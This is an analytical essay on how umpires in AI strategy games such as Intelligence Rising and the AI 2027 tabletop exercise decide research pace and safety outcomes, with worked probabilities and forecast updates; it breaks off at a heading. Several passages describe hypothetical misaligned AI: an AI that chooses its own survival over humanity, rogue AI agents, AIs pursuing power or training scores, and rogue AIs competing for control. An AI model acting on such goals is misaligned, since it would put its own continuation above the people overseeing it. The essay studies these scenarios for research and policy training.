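# How umpires' rulings in AI strategy games act as unstated models of AI races

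## What does an umpire decide in an AI strategy game, and why does that amount to a model?

In an AI strategy game, people play governments, AI companies and other powerful actors, and act out how the development of advanced AI might go. The players choose what their actors attempt, and an umpire decides the results, such as whether a research project succeeds, a treaty holds or a finished AI system turns out to be safe. Universities, charities and policy institutes run these games to train decision-makers and to explore futures for which no data exist yet.

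An umpire's ruling can be as short as a roll of dice. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session in which a dozen people played roles such as the US president, the president's chief of staff and the AI safety community. Adler played the AI. He was first told to roll for the AI's values, and a bad roll meant that the AI would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it had to pick between them. This result came from a rule about the world rather than from any player's decision. Under that rule, the values of the first powerful AI depend partly on luck, at odds that somebody had to choose. Adler explains the rule by saying that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as their makers want. A designer who expected careful engineering to determine the AI's values would have had no reason to roll dice for them.

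Wargamers call this work adjudication, which means deciding what happens in a game as a result of the players' moves. In some games the umpire is called a facilitator or game master. Others use a control team, or white cell. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) define this as one or more people who take part explicitly as adjudicators, and write that organisers bring one in when players might otherwise doubt the facilitator. A control team often also plays every actor that no player represents. If nobody plays the European Union, for example, the control team decides both what the EU attempts and whether it works.

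A turn in Intelligence Rising, one of the better documented AI games, starts with negotiation between the teams, which then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The umpire resolves all the moves together and tells the teams the results, some privately and some in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. Suppose the Chinese team tries to steal an AI model from an American company in the same turn in which the company pays for better security. To set the starting point for the next turn, the umpire has to decide whether the new defences were ready in time, who finds out about the attempt, and what a stolen model is worth to the thief.

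### Rigid and free adjudication

Military umpires faced the same task long before AI. The Prussians developed the war game, or *Kriegsspiel*, in the late 18th century, and its rule book grew increasingly complex during the 19th. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) notes that its tables gave, for instance, the casualties from musket fire at a certain range over a certain time. This was rigid adjudication, in which rules and tables set before play, along with dice rolls, determine the outcome. Free Kriegsspiel used few simple rules, or none, and left the outcome to the umpire's judgement during play.

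Rigid rules are fast, need no expert in the room and treat every team alike, but they don't cover moves the designer never thought of. A free umpire can rule on any move, but according to Turnitsa this takes a great deal of staff time and can let the referees' own opinions and biases affect the rulings. Players in AI games can propose almost any policy, so they often make moves the designer didn't foresee, and few of these games could run on tables alone.

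Most games therefore use semi-rigid adjudication, in which the umpire follows a formal system where it applies and uses judgement where it does not. In the matrix game, which Chris Engle invented, a player gives reasons why a move should succeed and opponents give reasons why it should fail. The umpire turns these arguments into a probability, and a die roll decides the result. One advantage over purely free rulings is that the umpire has to commit to a number before anyone knows the outcome.

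Adjudication by fixed rules depends on somebody's opinion, just as free adjudication does. OPAnalytics' *Adjudication*, a set of background notes for a 2020 wargaming course in Canberra, gives the example of board wargames that assign each military unit fixed numbers for attack, defence and movement. These numbers spare the umpire some judgement, but the game designer then needs good judgement to set them. A rule that an action succeeds on a roll of five or six also reflects somebody's opinion, though that opinion was formed before the game and is easier to inspect than an umpire's.

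### Three families of games

Intelligence Rising began in July 2017 as an unstructured role-play that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, explored with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. For the first two years, players picked their own roles and did whatever they could think of. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, count over 30 events with 3 to 70 participants. A five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 produced the first structured version. Its four teams, two states and two technology companies, each got two open-ended policy actions a turn. It also had a technology tree, a chart showing which AI advances must come before others. Players advance along it by assigning researchers and rolling dice.

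A charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, has overseen the game since 2022. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* lists five versions, including an educational board game and a free-form exercise for AI researchers and senior decision-makers. A standard session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years. The designers have updated the companies in the game, from Alphabet and Tencent in 2019 to OpenAI or DeepSeek in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The largest body of evidence on the game comes from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who drew on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. Their source was a structured elicitation from the game's three senior facilitators, so the people who made the rulings also described what happened. Outsiders can read an early technology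 tree, a description of the turn and a set of slides for players, but none of these is a full rulebook for the umpire.

The second family is the tabletop exercise of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly a governance researcher at OpenAI. The exercise grew out of AI 2027, the group's scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports over 30 four-hour runs with 8 to 14 players each. Players have come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, congressional offices and the press. In that version, play starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The group chose this moment because it was the last one in its scenario that felt anywhere close to a robust prediction.

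A newer version starts in January 2028, with an AI that works like a remote employee and matches the company's best engineers at coding. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes turns of about half an hour, each representing one to three months, and roles that include the AIs, the press and the public. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, using dice when the outcome is uncertain. Very little else about the mechanics is public. In a comment on *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, a call for developers to build an internet version, one volunteer asked for a write-up of the exercise and said the existing summary had almost no detail about the mechanics.

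RAND, an American policy research institute, runs the third family. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, explain that a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, cover four runs about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, cover ten more about a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, played by 119 officials, analysts and specialists. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in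 *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, describe later sessions using the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials per session played members of a cabinet.

The unit of play in the RAND exercises is a meeting, while in the other two families it is months or years. Players diagnose the crisis, discuss courses of action and recommend one. The format resembles what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call a decision game, in which the players' choices often feed a discussion without affecting the scenario. The organisers therefore make most of their rulings in advance, when they write the crisis. If they write that rogue AI agents attack the whole world's networks, they have already decided whether anyone could have contained them. The scenario is the part of the game that outsiders most need to examine, and RAND publishes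 after-action reports on its scenarios.

### Rulings as a transition rule

All of these games, different as they are, fit one line:

next state = f(present state, moves, chance; parameters)

The letter f stands for the transition rule, written or not, that turns the present position and the players' moves into the next position. The inputs before the semicolon can change from turn to turn. The parameters after it are numbers that stay fixed during a game, but a designer could adjust them without changing the structure.

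The player slides for Intelligence Rising, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give an example of each part. The *state* includes each team's hard power, soft power, cyber power and budget, the level of global stability, and the technologies that players have unlocked. Each team's *moves* are two actions, at least one of them public, and an assignment of all its AI researchers. *Chance* comes from several six-sided dice, and one *parameter* is the score that counts as a success, a five or a six.

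Suppose a team spends soft power on a campaign to attract talent, and the umpire allows it three dice. Each die succeeds on a five or six, a probability of 1/3. If the campaign needs one success, its chance is 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%. If it needs two, the chance is 7/27, or about 26%. The slides don't specify how many dice an action gets or how many successes it needs, so an umpire can make the campaign likely or unlikely to succeed without changing the published rule for what counts as a success.

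Besides the transition rule, which determines what happens, there is a separate *scoring rule*, which determines who has done well. On the slides, a team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology, either AGI or "CAIS" (comprehensive AI services, a collection of narrower systems that together do the work of a general one). Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if somebody develops such a technology with insufficient safety measures. These conditions give players a reason to seek dominance even if the real officials they represent would not. Other games leave scoring to the players. The newer AI Futures exercise asks them to act as their actor realistically would, so each player applies a private scoring rule. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, about a game for some 50 people,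 calls it more "scientific" to let a simulation run without victory conditions, but chooses to include a win state because players need one to find the game satisfying.

An umpire who rules by feel also applies some f. Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of one free-form game, in which three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. By 2035 unemployment is 17.1%, but people are mostly content, thanks to social services such as a universal basic income. AGI exists, and sources' confidence in its safety ranges from 25% to 75%. The facilitator determined both the technical progress and the effects of the players' actions. The ruling makes sense only to someone who believes something like this: AI on this scale puts about a sixth of the workforce out of work, and income support heads off the unrest one might expect to follow. Nobody had written down either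 claim as a rule.

This argument would apply even to an umpire who flips coins, because any behaviour fits a function with a chance term. A single game also reveals little of f, since six turns yield only six transitions, which countless different rules could have produced. Calling the rulings a model is informative only if the umpire treats similar positions alike, for similar reasons. Avin and colleagues give some reason to think umpires do this. They write that outcomes in the free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", which they tried to improve by keeping up with AI research, and that they used the debrief after each game to collect players' disagreements with the rulings. But f also depends on things other than the umpire's views about AI. According to the Canberra notes, a ruling should be plausible to the players and arrive in time, and an umpire under those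 pressures will sometimes choose the outcome that the players will accept.

Organisers draw conclusions about the world from their games, and anyone who uses those conclusions is relying on the transition rule that helped to produce them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the destabilising effects of AI races among the insights from their 43 games, and the AI Futures Project says more than a dozen earlier exercises informed the AI 2027 scenario. Organisers might answer that they never set out to model anything. Rich Girven, a co-author of RAND's pandemic study, says the series aims for preparedness, not prediction, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool. That is a fair defence of a pure drill, but it is weaker when organisers also draw conclusions about the world from play.

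### Structure, parameters and omissions

The assumptions inside a transition rule come in three kinds, and a critic has to look for each in a different way.

A model's structure determines what can affect what. On one sample card in the Intelligence Rising slides, automated propaganda adds a point of soft power to the team that develops it. The card doesn't lower global stability, although one could easily imagine propaganda wearing down trust everywhere, including at home. An early version of the game used a single measure of "world chaos" for many harms of AI, including the chance that excitement about AI would distract states from inequality and climate change. Combining these harms into one number implies that calm in one area can make up for trouble in another. To change assumptions like these, a designer has to change which parts of the game affect each other.

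Parameters set how likely events are and how fast they happen. The five or six needed on the die is a parameter, and so is the three-point lead that wins the game. In Adler's session, an important parameter was the pace of AI progress, which followed the AI 2027 forecast. Whether the players could have slowed that pace is a question of structure. Parameters are the easiest to argue about, because a sceptic can propose another number and ask for the game to be run again.

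Omissions are the things that can never happen in a game, and its record doesn't show them because no umpire ever rules on them. The Intelligence Rising slides, for example, have conditions under which one team wins and conditions under which everyone loses, but none under which everyone wins. Omissions are whatever the rules leave out if the game is rigid, or whatever the umpire never thinks of if it is free.

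Even the length of a turn can rule out some events. If teams commit to their moves at the same time and each round represents two years, no government can respond to a rival's breakthrough until the next round. In the AI Futures exercise, where a turn covers one to three months, a government can respond much sooner.

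## How do the games decide how fast AI advances?

The length of a turn also limits how fast AI can improve. Within that limit, each game needs a rule for research, and the two best documented families of games use very different rules. In Intelligence Rising, teams assign researchers to projects and roll dice, so the pace of AI depends on their choices and on chance. The AI Futures exercise takes the pace from a published forecast.

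### Research by dice

Each team in Intelligence Rising has a few units of "talent", which stand for its AI researchers. Every round, the team divides them between research, which opens up new technologies, and development, which turns known technologies into products and capabilities. The technology tree has four levels. According to Avin and colleagues, a project gets one die for each unit of talent.

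The public rules have a gap here. The player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, give the five-or-six rule for actions in general, but no separate rule for research. Suppose that research uses the same dice and that one success is enough. Each die then fails with probability 2/3, and a project with n dice succeeds with probability

P(n) = 1 − (2/3)ⁿ

A team waits 1/P(n) rounds on average for an advance, and a round represents two years. For a team that keeps the same number of dice and climbs at most one level a round, this gives:

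| Dice on the project | Chance per round | Average time per level | Average time for four levels | Chance of four levels in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6.0 years | 24.0 years | 5% |
| 2 | 56% | 3.6 years | 14.4 years | 26% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8 years | 11.4 years | 54% |
| 6 | 91% | 2.2 years | 8.8 years | 94% |

Ten years is the short end of CSER's range for a typical game, so a team with three dice has about an even chance of reaching the top level before a short game ends.

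More researchers help, but each one adds less than the one before. An exponent can measure this. If speed grows with talent to the power e, doubling the talent multiplies the speed by 2^e, so an exponent of 1 means that twice the researchers work twice as fast. In the game, going from one die to two raises the chance of an advance from 33% to 56%, an exponent of 0.74. The exponent is 0.37 when going from three dice to six, and 0.12 from six to twelve.

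The returns fall because a project can use only one success per round. Six dice on one project produce two successes on average, but the team gains nothing from the second. Putting each die on a different project raises the expected number of advances per round from 0.91 to two. The rule therefore implies that an AI lab can pursue more projects by hiring but can't do much to speed up a single breakthrough.

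This changes if an advance needs two successes. Three dice then succeed 26% of the time and six dice 65%, so the exponent from three to six dice rises from 0.37 to 1.32. Doubling the staff now more than doubles the speed, and a team with a single die can't succeed at all. Merging several AI projects, which looks wasteful under the one-success rule, now looks like the obvious way to win. An umpire who asks for a second success because a technology sounds difficult may not notice that this also makes merging more attractive.

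### Two years per level

If a team can climb at most one level a round, climbing four levels takes at least four rounds, or eight years, however much talent the team has. According to the slides, a session should last four to six rounds. In a four-round session, a team can climb four levels only if it succeeds on every roll, and a team with three dice has a 25% chance of doing so.

With several teams at work, the whole field advances at close to the maximum speed. Suppose four teams each put three dice on the next level, and a published advance opens the following level to everyone. The chance that at least one team succeeds in a given round is 1 − (2/3)¹², or 99%. The most advanced AI then moves up one level in almost every two-year round, and the dice mostly determine which team gets there first.

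Some advances also speed up later AI research. On one sample card, the team that develops a general language model gains a unit of talent. If each of the first three advances did this, a team that started with three dice would need 9.8 years on average for the four levels, compared with 11.4 years without the bonus. A team that started with one die would need about 15 years instead of 24. The bonus saves less time as a team approaches one advance per round.

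These rules therefore exclude a takeoff within months, in which AI systems take over AI research and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year. The umpire could get around this by letting a team climb several levels in one round, although nothing in the public rules suggests it. The designer could also put most of the change into the last level, since the dice determine only how long a level takes and the technology tree determines how much AI improves on reaching it. A step from useful office software to AGI could then bring more change than the three steps before it, but the world would still have had two years since the previous level to prepare.

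Within the limit, players have a lot of influence. They can hire researchers, lure them away from rivals, or move them from research to products. In one reported game, Chinese attacks left Alphabet with a single die for its attempt at AGI. The roll had a two-in-three chance of failing, and it failed. Stopping AI progress is harder, because the slides require every team to assign all its talent every turn, and companies that no player controls can keep advancing even when all the teams agree to hold back.

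### A pace taken from a forecast

In the AI Futures exercise that Adler joined, the AI's abilities grew at the pace of AI 2027. One reported game began about nine months before superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at practically everything). With turns of one to three months, players would have three to nine turns before that point. In Intelligence Rising, the same nine months would fill less than half of one round.

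*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the forecast behind the exercise, is a story with dates and numbers about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. Its main quantity is a research speed-up multiplier, which an unsigned teaching guide to *AI 2027* defines as the speed of AI research with help from AI divided by its speed without that help. The guide gives the scenario's values as 1.5 for the AI system Agent-1, 3 for Agent-2 and 4 for a fleet of 200,000 copies of Agent-3.

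With a multiplier of 4, three months of work produce a year of ordinary progress. This progress includes better AI researchers, which raise the multiplier again, so each stage tends to be shorter than the last. In a separate game by Contrary Research, set in the same scenario, AI systems make a year's progress every week by late 2027, a multiplier of about 52. At that speed, AI research advances by two ordinary years in the two weeks a government might take to arrange a meeting.

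The exercise follows a single path from a forecast that was much less certain. Kokotajlo and his co-authors explain in a note added to the scenario in November 2025 that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their medians were somewhat later. By their own estimates, then, AGI was more likely than not to arrive after the date in the story. In Adler's session, the players rolled dice for the AI's values but took the pace as given, though the designers were unsure about both. The players could just as easily have rolled for the pace, with some results giving them two extra years.

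A fast pace is a good choice for training, because a crisis exercise should concentrate on the dangerous case, and officials who can cope with nine months can probably cope with three years. But this reasoning doesn't help estimate how often a treaty would arrive in time, because that depends heavily on the number of turns.

### How the forecast has moved

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's numbers with what happened and found that real progress had gone about 65% as fast. In July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. An umpire could apply the 75% figure by stretching the last nine months before superintelligence to twelve, which would give players with three-month turns a fourth turn.

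The AI Futures Project also publishes forecasts for a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In April, the Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that they now estimate that the length of programming task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5.

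By August they preferred another measure, how much AI speeds up programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe a simple version with three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain is the speed-up minus one, so it must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which they derive from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would move the date up to November 2027.

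After weighing other evidence, Kokotajlo put his median date for an Automated Coder at November 2027, Brendan Halstead at January 2029 and Lifland at January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after 2070. Although the three work together, use the same model and know the same evidence, an umpire who draws on their work still has to decide whose date to use.

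The latest revision was the largest. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. These forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without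 AI.

Within one year, the same group found that its scenario was too fast by a third or more, and then that it was too slow by five months. The two findings aren't strictly comparable, because the first averages many measures and the second covers only one, at one company. But an exercise built on any one of these estimates would soon have been out of date. The newer version of the exercise, set in January 2028, would begin too late if the November forecast is right.

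### What happens when players interfere

A forecast gives the pace of AI progress when nobody interferes, but players often interfere. In one reported game, the United States led an agreement to pause AI development. In another, missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. The forecast doesn't cover either event, so the umpire has to decide how much each one slows research.

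Economists have an equation for this kind of question. Charles Jones proposed it in the 1990s to describe how research drives economic growth, and models of AI takeoff from 2025 and 2026 often build on it. If A is the quality of AI software and L is the amount of research effort, then

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well researchers work in parallel, and is the same kind of exponent as the talent dice use. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero, each improvement in the software makes the next improvement of the same proportion require more research.

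While humans do the research, L grows slowly and progress stays fairly steady. Once AI does the research, better software also increases research effort. If L grows in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which exponent is larger. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of software quality takes 13% less time than the one before, and progress speeds up until something outside the equation, such as computing power, runs short. With β = 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows. The accelerating case is often called a software-only singularity because it needs no additional hardware. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which this case leads to superintelligence in around a year.

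The equation also explains why they consider speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive. With λ = 0.5, that speed-up requires 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much research effort.

An umpire could use the same exponent to rule on the missile strikes. If the strikes destroy half the computing power on which the AI researchers run, they halve L at every later stage. Research then goes 2^(−λ) times as fast, and the nine months to superintelligence become 9 × 2^λ months. If λ is 1, research runs at half speed and the strikes delay superintelligence by nine months. With 0.74, the value the talent dice give between one die and two, the delay is six months. With 0.37, the value between three and six, it is less than three months, or about one turn. An umpire who rules by feel that the strikes "roughly halve" progress has chosen a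 λ close to 1. This makes attacks on data centres look about as effective as they could be if returns to research don't increase.

The Project has begun to model this sort of intervention. According to the longer text of the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, its model now simulates the training run of the leading AI system. In the model, a better research idea helps only after the company has trained a new system with it, which makes takeoff somewhat slower. The change also lets the model predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. Facilitators of the exercise could look up the effect of a treaty or an attack in the model and adjust the answer, and players could then dispute a specific parameter.

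### The two games in the same equation

In Intelligence Rising, λ falls from 0.74 towards zero as a team grows. If every level needs the same roll and improves AI by the same proportion, β is zero, so ideas never get harder to find. That should favour an explosion. But better AI adds talent one die at a time rather than in proportion to its quality, and a limit of one advance per team on the tree's main path every two years cancels out an otherwise very optimistic rule about research.

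Such a limit is defensible because some research steps must happen in sequence however many researchers there are, and factories, power lines and regulators don't speed up just because a laboratory does. To allow for unknown steps of this kind, Halstead gives a 25% chance that the period from the Automated Coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly everything must last at least six months. Intelligence Rising always makes each level take at least two years. The designers probably chose two-year rounds to fit a decade into an afternoon, and the limit on takeoff speed was a side effect.

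In the AI Futures exercise, the forecast already gives A for every month, and the players' moves enter the equation only if the umpire adds them. This makes the default pace very clear but leaves every departure from it to the umpire's free judgement.

### Was the sped-up timeline too fast?

The designers of Intelligence Rising deliberately made AI progress fast, and they told players about this bias in every debrief. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the "sped-up timeline" among the game's limitations and explained why they had chosen it. They couldn't realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, so transformative AI had to arrive while today's institutions were still recognisable. Role-play also works best with large, uncertain changes, and a fast timeline makes sessions more dramatic. Finally, they argued that if such changes might come within decades, preparing decision-makers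 for them was of the highest importance.

Only the last of these reasons concerns the real world, and it is about what is worth preparing for rather than what is likely. The designers called fairly rapid progress an assumption that was far from certain, so a player who took the pace as a prediction would have misread them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later listed the potential for rapid, transformative change in AI capabilities among the main insights from their games. But the games had assumed fast progress from the start, so this insight isn't independent evidence for it.

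Events outside the games give better support for a fast pace. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. The best measured figure was then about five hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The 12-hour figure was rough, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, but METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which also supports a fast pace.

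The game's pace may even have been too slow. A team that started in 2020 and never failed a roll would have reached the fourth level in 2028, and a team with three dice would have needed until 2031 on average. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. They have been wrong in both directions within a year, so their forecast is weak evidence about the exact date, but it is better evidence that a pace the game's designers had to apologise for in 2020 no longer looks extreme.

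Even if the arrival date is about right, two-year rounds may still be too long. Progress could take eight years overall with most of the change in the last few months, and players of Intelligence Rising would never experience those months one at a time. In a game that starts at the end of 2026 with two-year rounds, the first world update describes the end of 2028. The teams would assign their researchers once, and before they could do so again, the whole year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research would have passed.

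## How do the games decide whether safety work succeeds?

In Intelligence Rising, a team that builds AGI or CAIS wins only if the system is safe. If it isn't, everyone loses, including teams that never tried to build one. The umpire therefore needs a safety check, which is a dice roll or judgement that decides whether a finished system is safe. The player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, don't define how much safety work is enough.

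Players report that safety technologies are on the same board as capabilities and that teams use the same researchers for both, so safety work slows a team down. In one game, Alphabet persuaded the United States to put all its researchers on "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. With this and other safety technologies on the board, Alphabet thought it had a reasonable chance of passing the check. China later chose to build CAIS and spent years validating its safety procedures. The umpire then rolled a ten-sided die, and the system was safe.

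The account doesn't give the number China needed to roll, and the umpire had to decide how much the safety work improved the odds. Suppose a system with no safety work is safe on a roll of five or higher on a ten-sided die, a 60% chance, and each safety technology lowers the required number by one. Two technologies then give an 80% chance, and four make the system certain to be safe. An umpire could instead let each technology halve the remaining risk. Two would then give 90% and four 97.5%, but no amount of safety work would guarantee safety.

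The game's three senior facilitators say they varied slightly in how they decided an advanced AI system's level of safety. But more than one team can finish building such a system, so a small difference in the chance that each one is safe can become a large difference in the chance of a good ending.

### Separate rolls

The losing condition applies to any transformative system, whoever built it. If the umpire checks each team's system separately, and one unsafe system spoils the ending, then

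P(good ending) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where s₁ is the chance that the first team's system is safe, and so on for all n teams that finish. At 80% each, one team gives a good ending 80% of the time, two teams 64% and three teams 51%. An umpire who thinks 70% is fairer differs from this by 10 percentage points when one team finishes. When three finish, the chance of a good ending is 34%, and the difference has grown to 17 points.

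A game can need a second safety check even if the first safe system wins, because the umpire resolves two years of research at once and rivals can easily finish within two years of each other. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario with three strong American companies, the two rivals are only one month behind the leader.

The talent dice also make a tie likely. Suppose four teams each put three dice on the final technology and need one success. Each has a 70% chance of finishing that round, so on average 2.8 teams finish together. If each finished system has an 80% chance of being safe, each team has a 14% chance of finishing with an unsafe one (0.70 × 0.20), and the chance that at least one team does so is about 45% (1 − 0.86⁴). A player who has heard the 80% figure may not realise that the overall risk is this high.

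### One shared roll

An umpire who rolls separately for each lab assumes that one lab's success at safety is independent of another's. The umpire could instead assume that all the labs train similar systems by similar methods, so the methods either work for everyone or fail for everyone, and roll only once. If that roll has an 80% chance of success, the chance of a good ending stays at 80% however many teams finish.

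A shared roll can still reward a careful team if the umpire treats it as the difficulty of making AI safe, which is the same for all teams, and compares each team's safety work with it. The chance of a good ending is then the least careful team's chance of success. If three teams have 90%, 80% and 60% chances of success, the chance of a good ending is 60% with a shared roll and 43% with separate rolls. If the most careful team improves from 90% to 100%, the chance of a good ending rises to 48% with separate rolls but stays at 60% with a shared roll.

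By choosing between the two rules, the umpire makes an assumption about AI that affects which policies look wise. A treaty that reduces three projects to one raises the chance of a good ending from 51% to 80% under separate rolls, but doesn't change it under a shared roll unless the surviving project uses the extra time to find better methods. Players who merge their projects and get a good ending may conclude that merging made the world safer, when it helped only because the umpire rolled separately for each project.

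Players have almost no way to find out whether the umpire rolls separately for each team or once for all of them. When only one team finishes, the two rules are identical. When three teams finish, each with an 80% chance that its system is safe, separate rolls produce a mixture of safe and unsafe systems 48% of the time, and a shared roll never does. But an umpire who rolls for the teams in turn can stop at the first failure, because everyone has already lost, so players may never see the mixture.

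Separate rolls also don't fit well with how teams in the reported game did their safety research. China and the United States agreed to put this research in the public domain, and the American work on coherent extrapolated volition was meant for Alphabet's AI. If several teams rely on the same published method, a flaw in it should affect them all. With separate rolls, the teams share the method's benefits, but whether it fails is decided independently for each team.

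The right number of rolls also depends on what counts as one AI. Kokotajlo said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that one to five companies might each run one to three top models, with a million copies of each. He regards this as about ten minds that would decide almost everything. Nobody would roll separately for each copy of a model, because the copies all have the same values. But if each of the ten minds has an 80% chance of success, separate rolls give a good ending only 11% of the time, while one shared roll gives it 80% of the time. An umpire who isn't sure whether failures are shared can combine the two rules. If there is an even chance that they are, three teams with an 80% chance each get a good ending 66% of the time.

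### Can safe systems protect against an unsafe one?

Both rules assume that a single unsafe system is fatal. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an essay by a player in an exercise based on AI 2027, examines that assumption. It discusses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption", which holds that if researchers can make AI safe, safe AIs can compete for control just as hard as rogue ones, and the side with more resources should win.

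In its most hopeful form, this means that one safe system is enough to protect everyone. The chance of a good ending is then 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, and more teams make the world safer:

| Teams that finish, at 80% each | Separate rolls, one unsafe system is fatal | One shared roll | Separate rolls, one safe system is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% | 99% |

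The essay questions the hopeful version. To win such a contest, people might have to hand the whole defence to AIs that act at superhuman speed, and those AIs would have to be trustworthy. The last column also ignores the damage the fight would do. Still, an umpire who uses the first column has taken a side in this dispute and given the players a reason to want fewer projects, whereas the last column would give them a reason to want more.

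### Drawing the AI's goals

In the AI Futures exercise, chance determines the AI's goals, and the person playing the AI then decides what it does. Adler rolled for his AI's values before he began playing it. A player in two other sessions says the goals were drawn from a distribution that included aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two.

Neither account gives the odds. The best public guide to what the draw might cover is a companion document to AI 2027. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, distinguishes six kinds of goal that an advanced AI could end up with:

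- following its written specification, the document in which its developers set out how it should behave
- doing what the developers intended, even where the specification differs
- following a distorted version of either, such as a loose idea of honesty
- getting high scores from the training process
- pursuing things that tended to bring high scores in training, such as knowledge or power
- something else, perhaps an ideology or a morality of its own

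An AI could also have a mixture of goals, either weighing two against each other all the time or following one in some situations and another in the rest. Adler's AI resembles the second type, since it would do right by humanity until its survival was at stake. The document ends with the forecasters' guesses at how likely each outcome is. A facilitator could use these as the odds, though the players' accounts don't mention this.

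The timing of the draw matters as much as the odds. If it comes at the start, no safety work during the game can change the first AI's goals. Safety work can only help players notice a bad draw and respond to it. Let g be the chance that the draw is good, d the chance that players detect bad goals in time, and r the chance that they can then repair the situation. This gives:

P(good ending) = g + (1 − g) × d × r

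Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system is safe, a 50% chance that testing detects an unsafe system, and a 50% chance that someone can then repair the situation. The chance of a good ending is 62.5%. Perfect testing raises this to 75%, but if nobody can repair the situation, the chance is 50% however good the testing is. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, safety research raises the chance that the system is safe in the first place.

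A facilitator could soften this by drawing the AI's goals again whenever a company trains a new AI, with better odds if the company has invested in safety. Such a rule would fit the exercise easily, since Adler's AI became better every round at training more powerful systems. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether facilitators use one, so a player who spends two turns on alignment research can't tell whether the research changes the AI's goals or only the chance of detecting them.

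### When a person plays the AI

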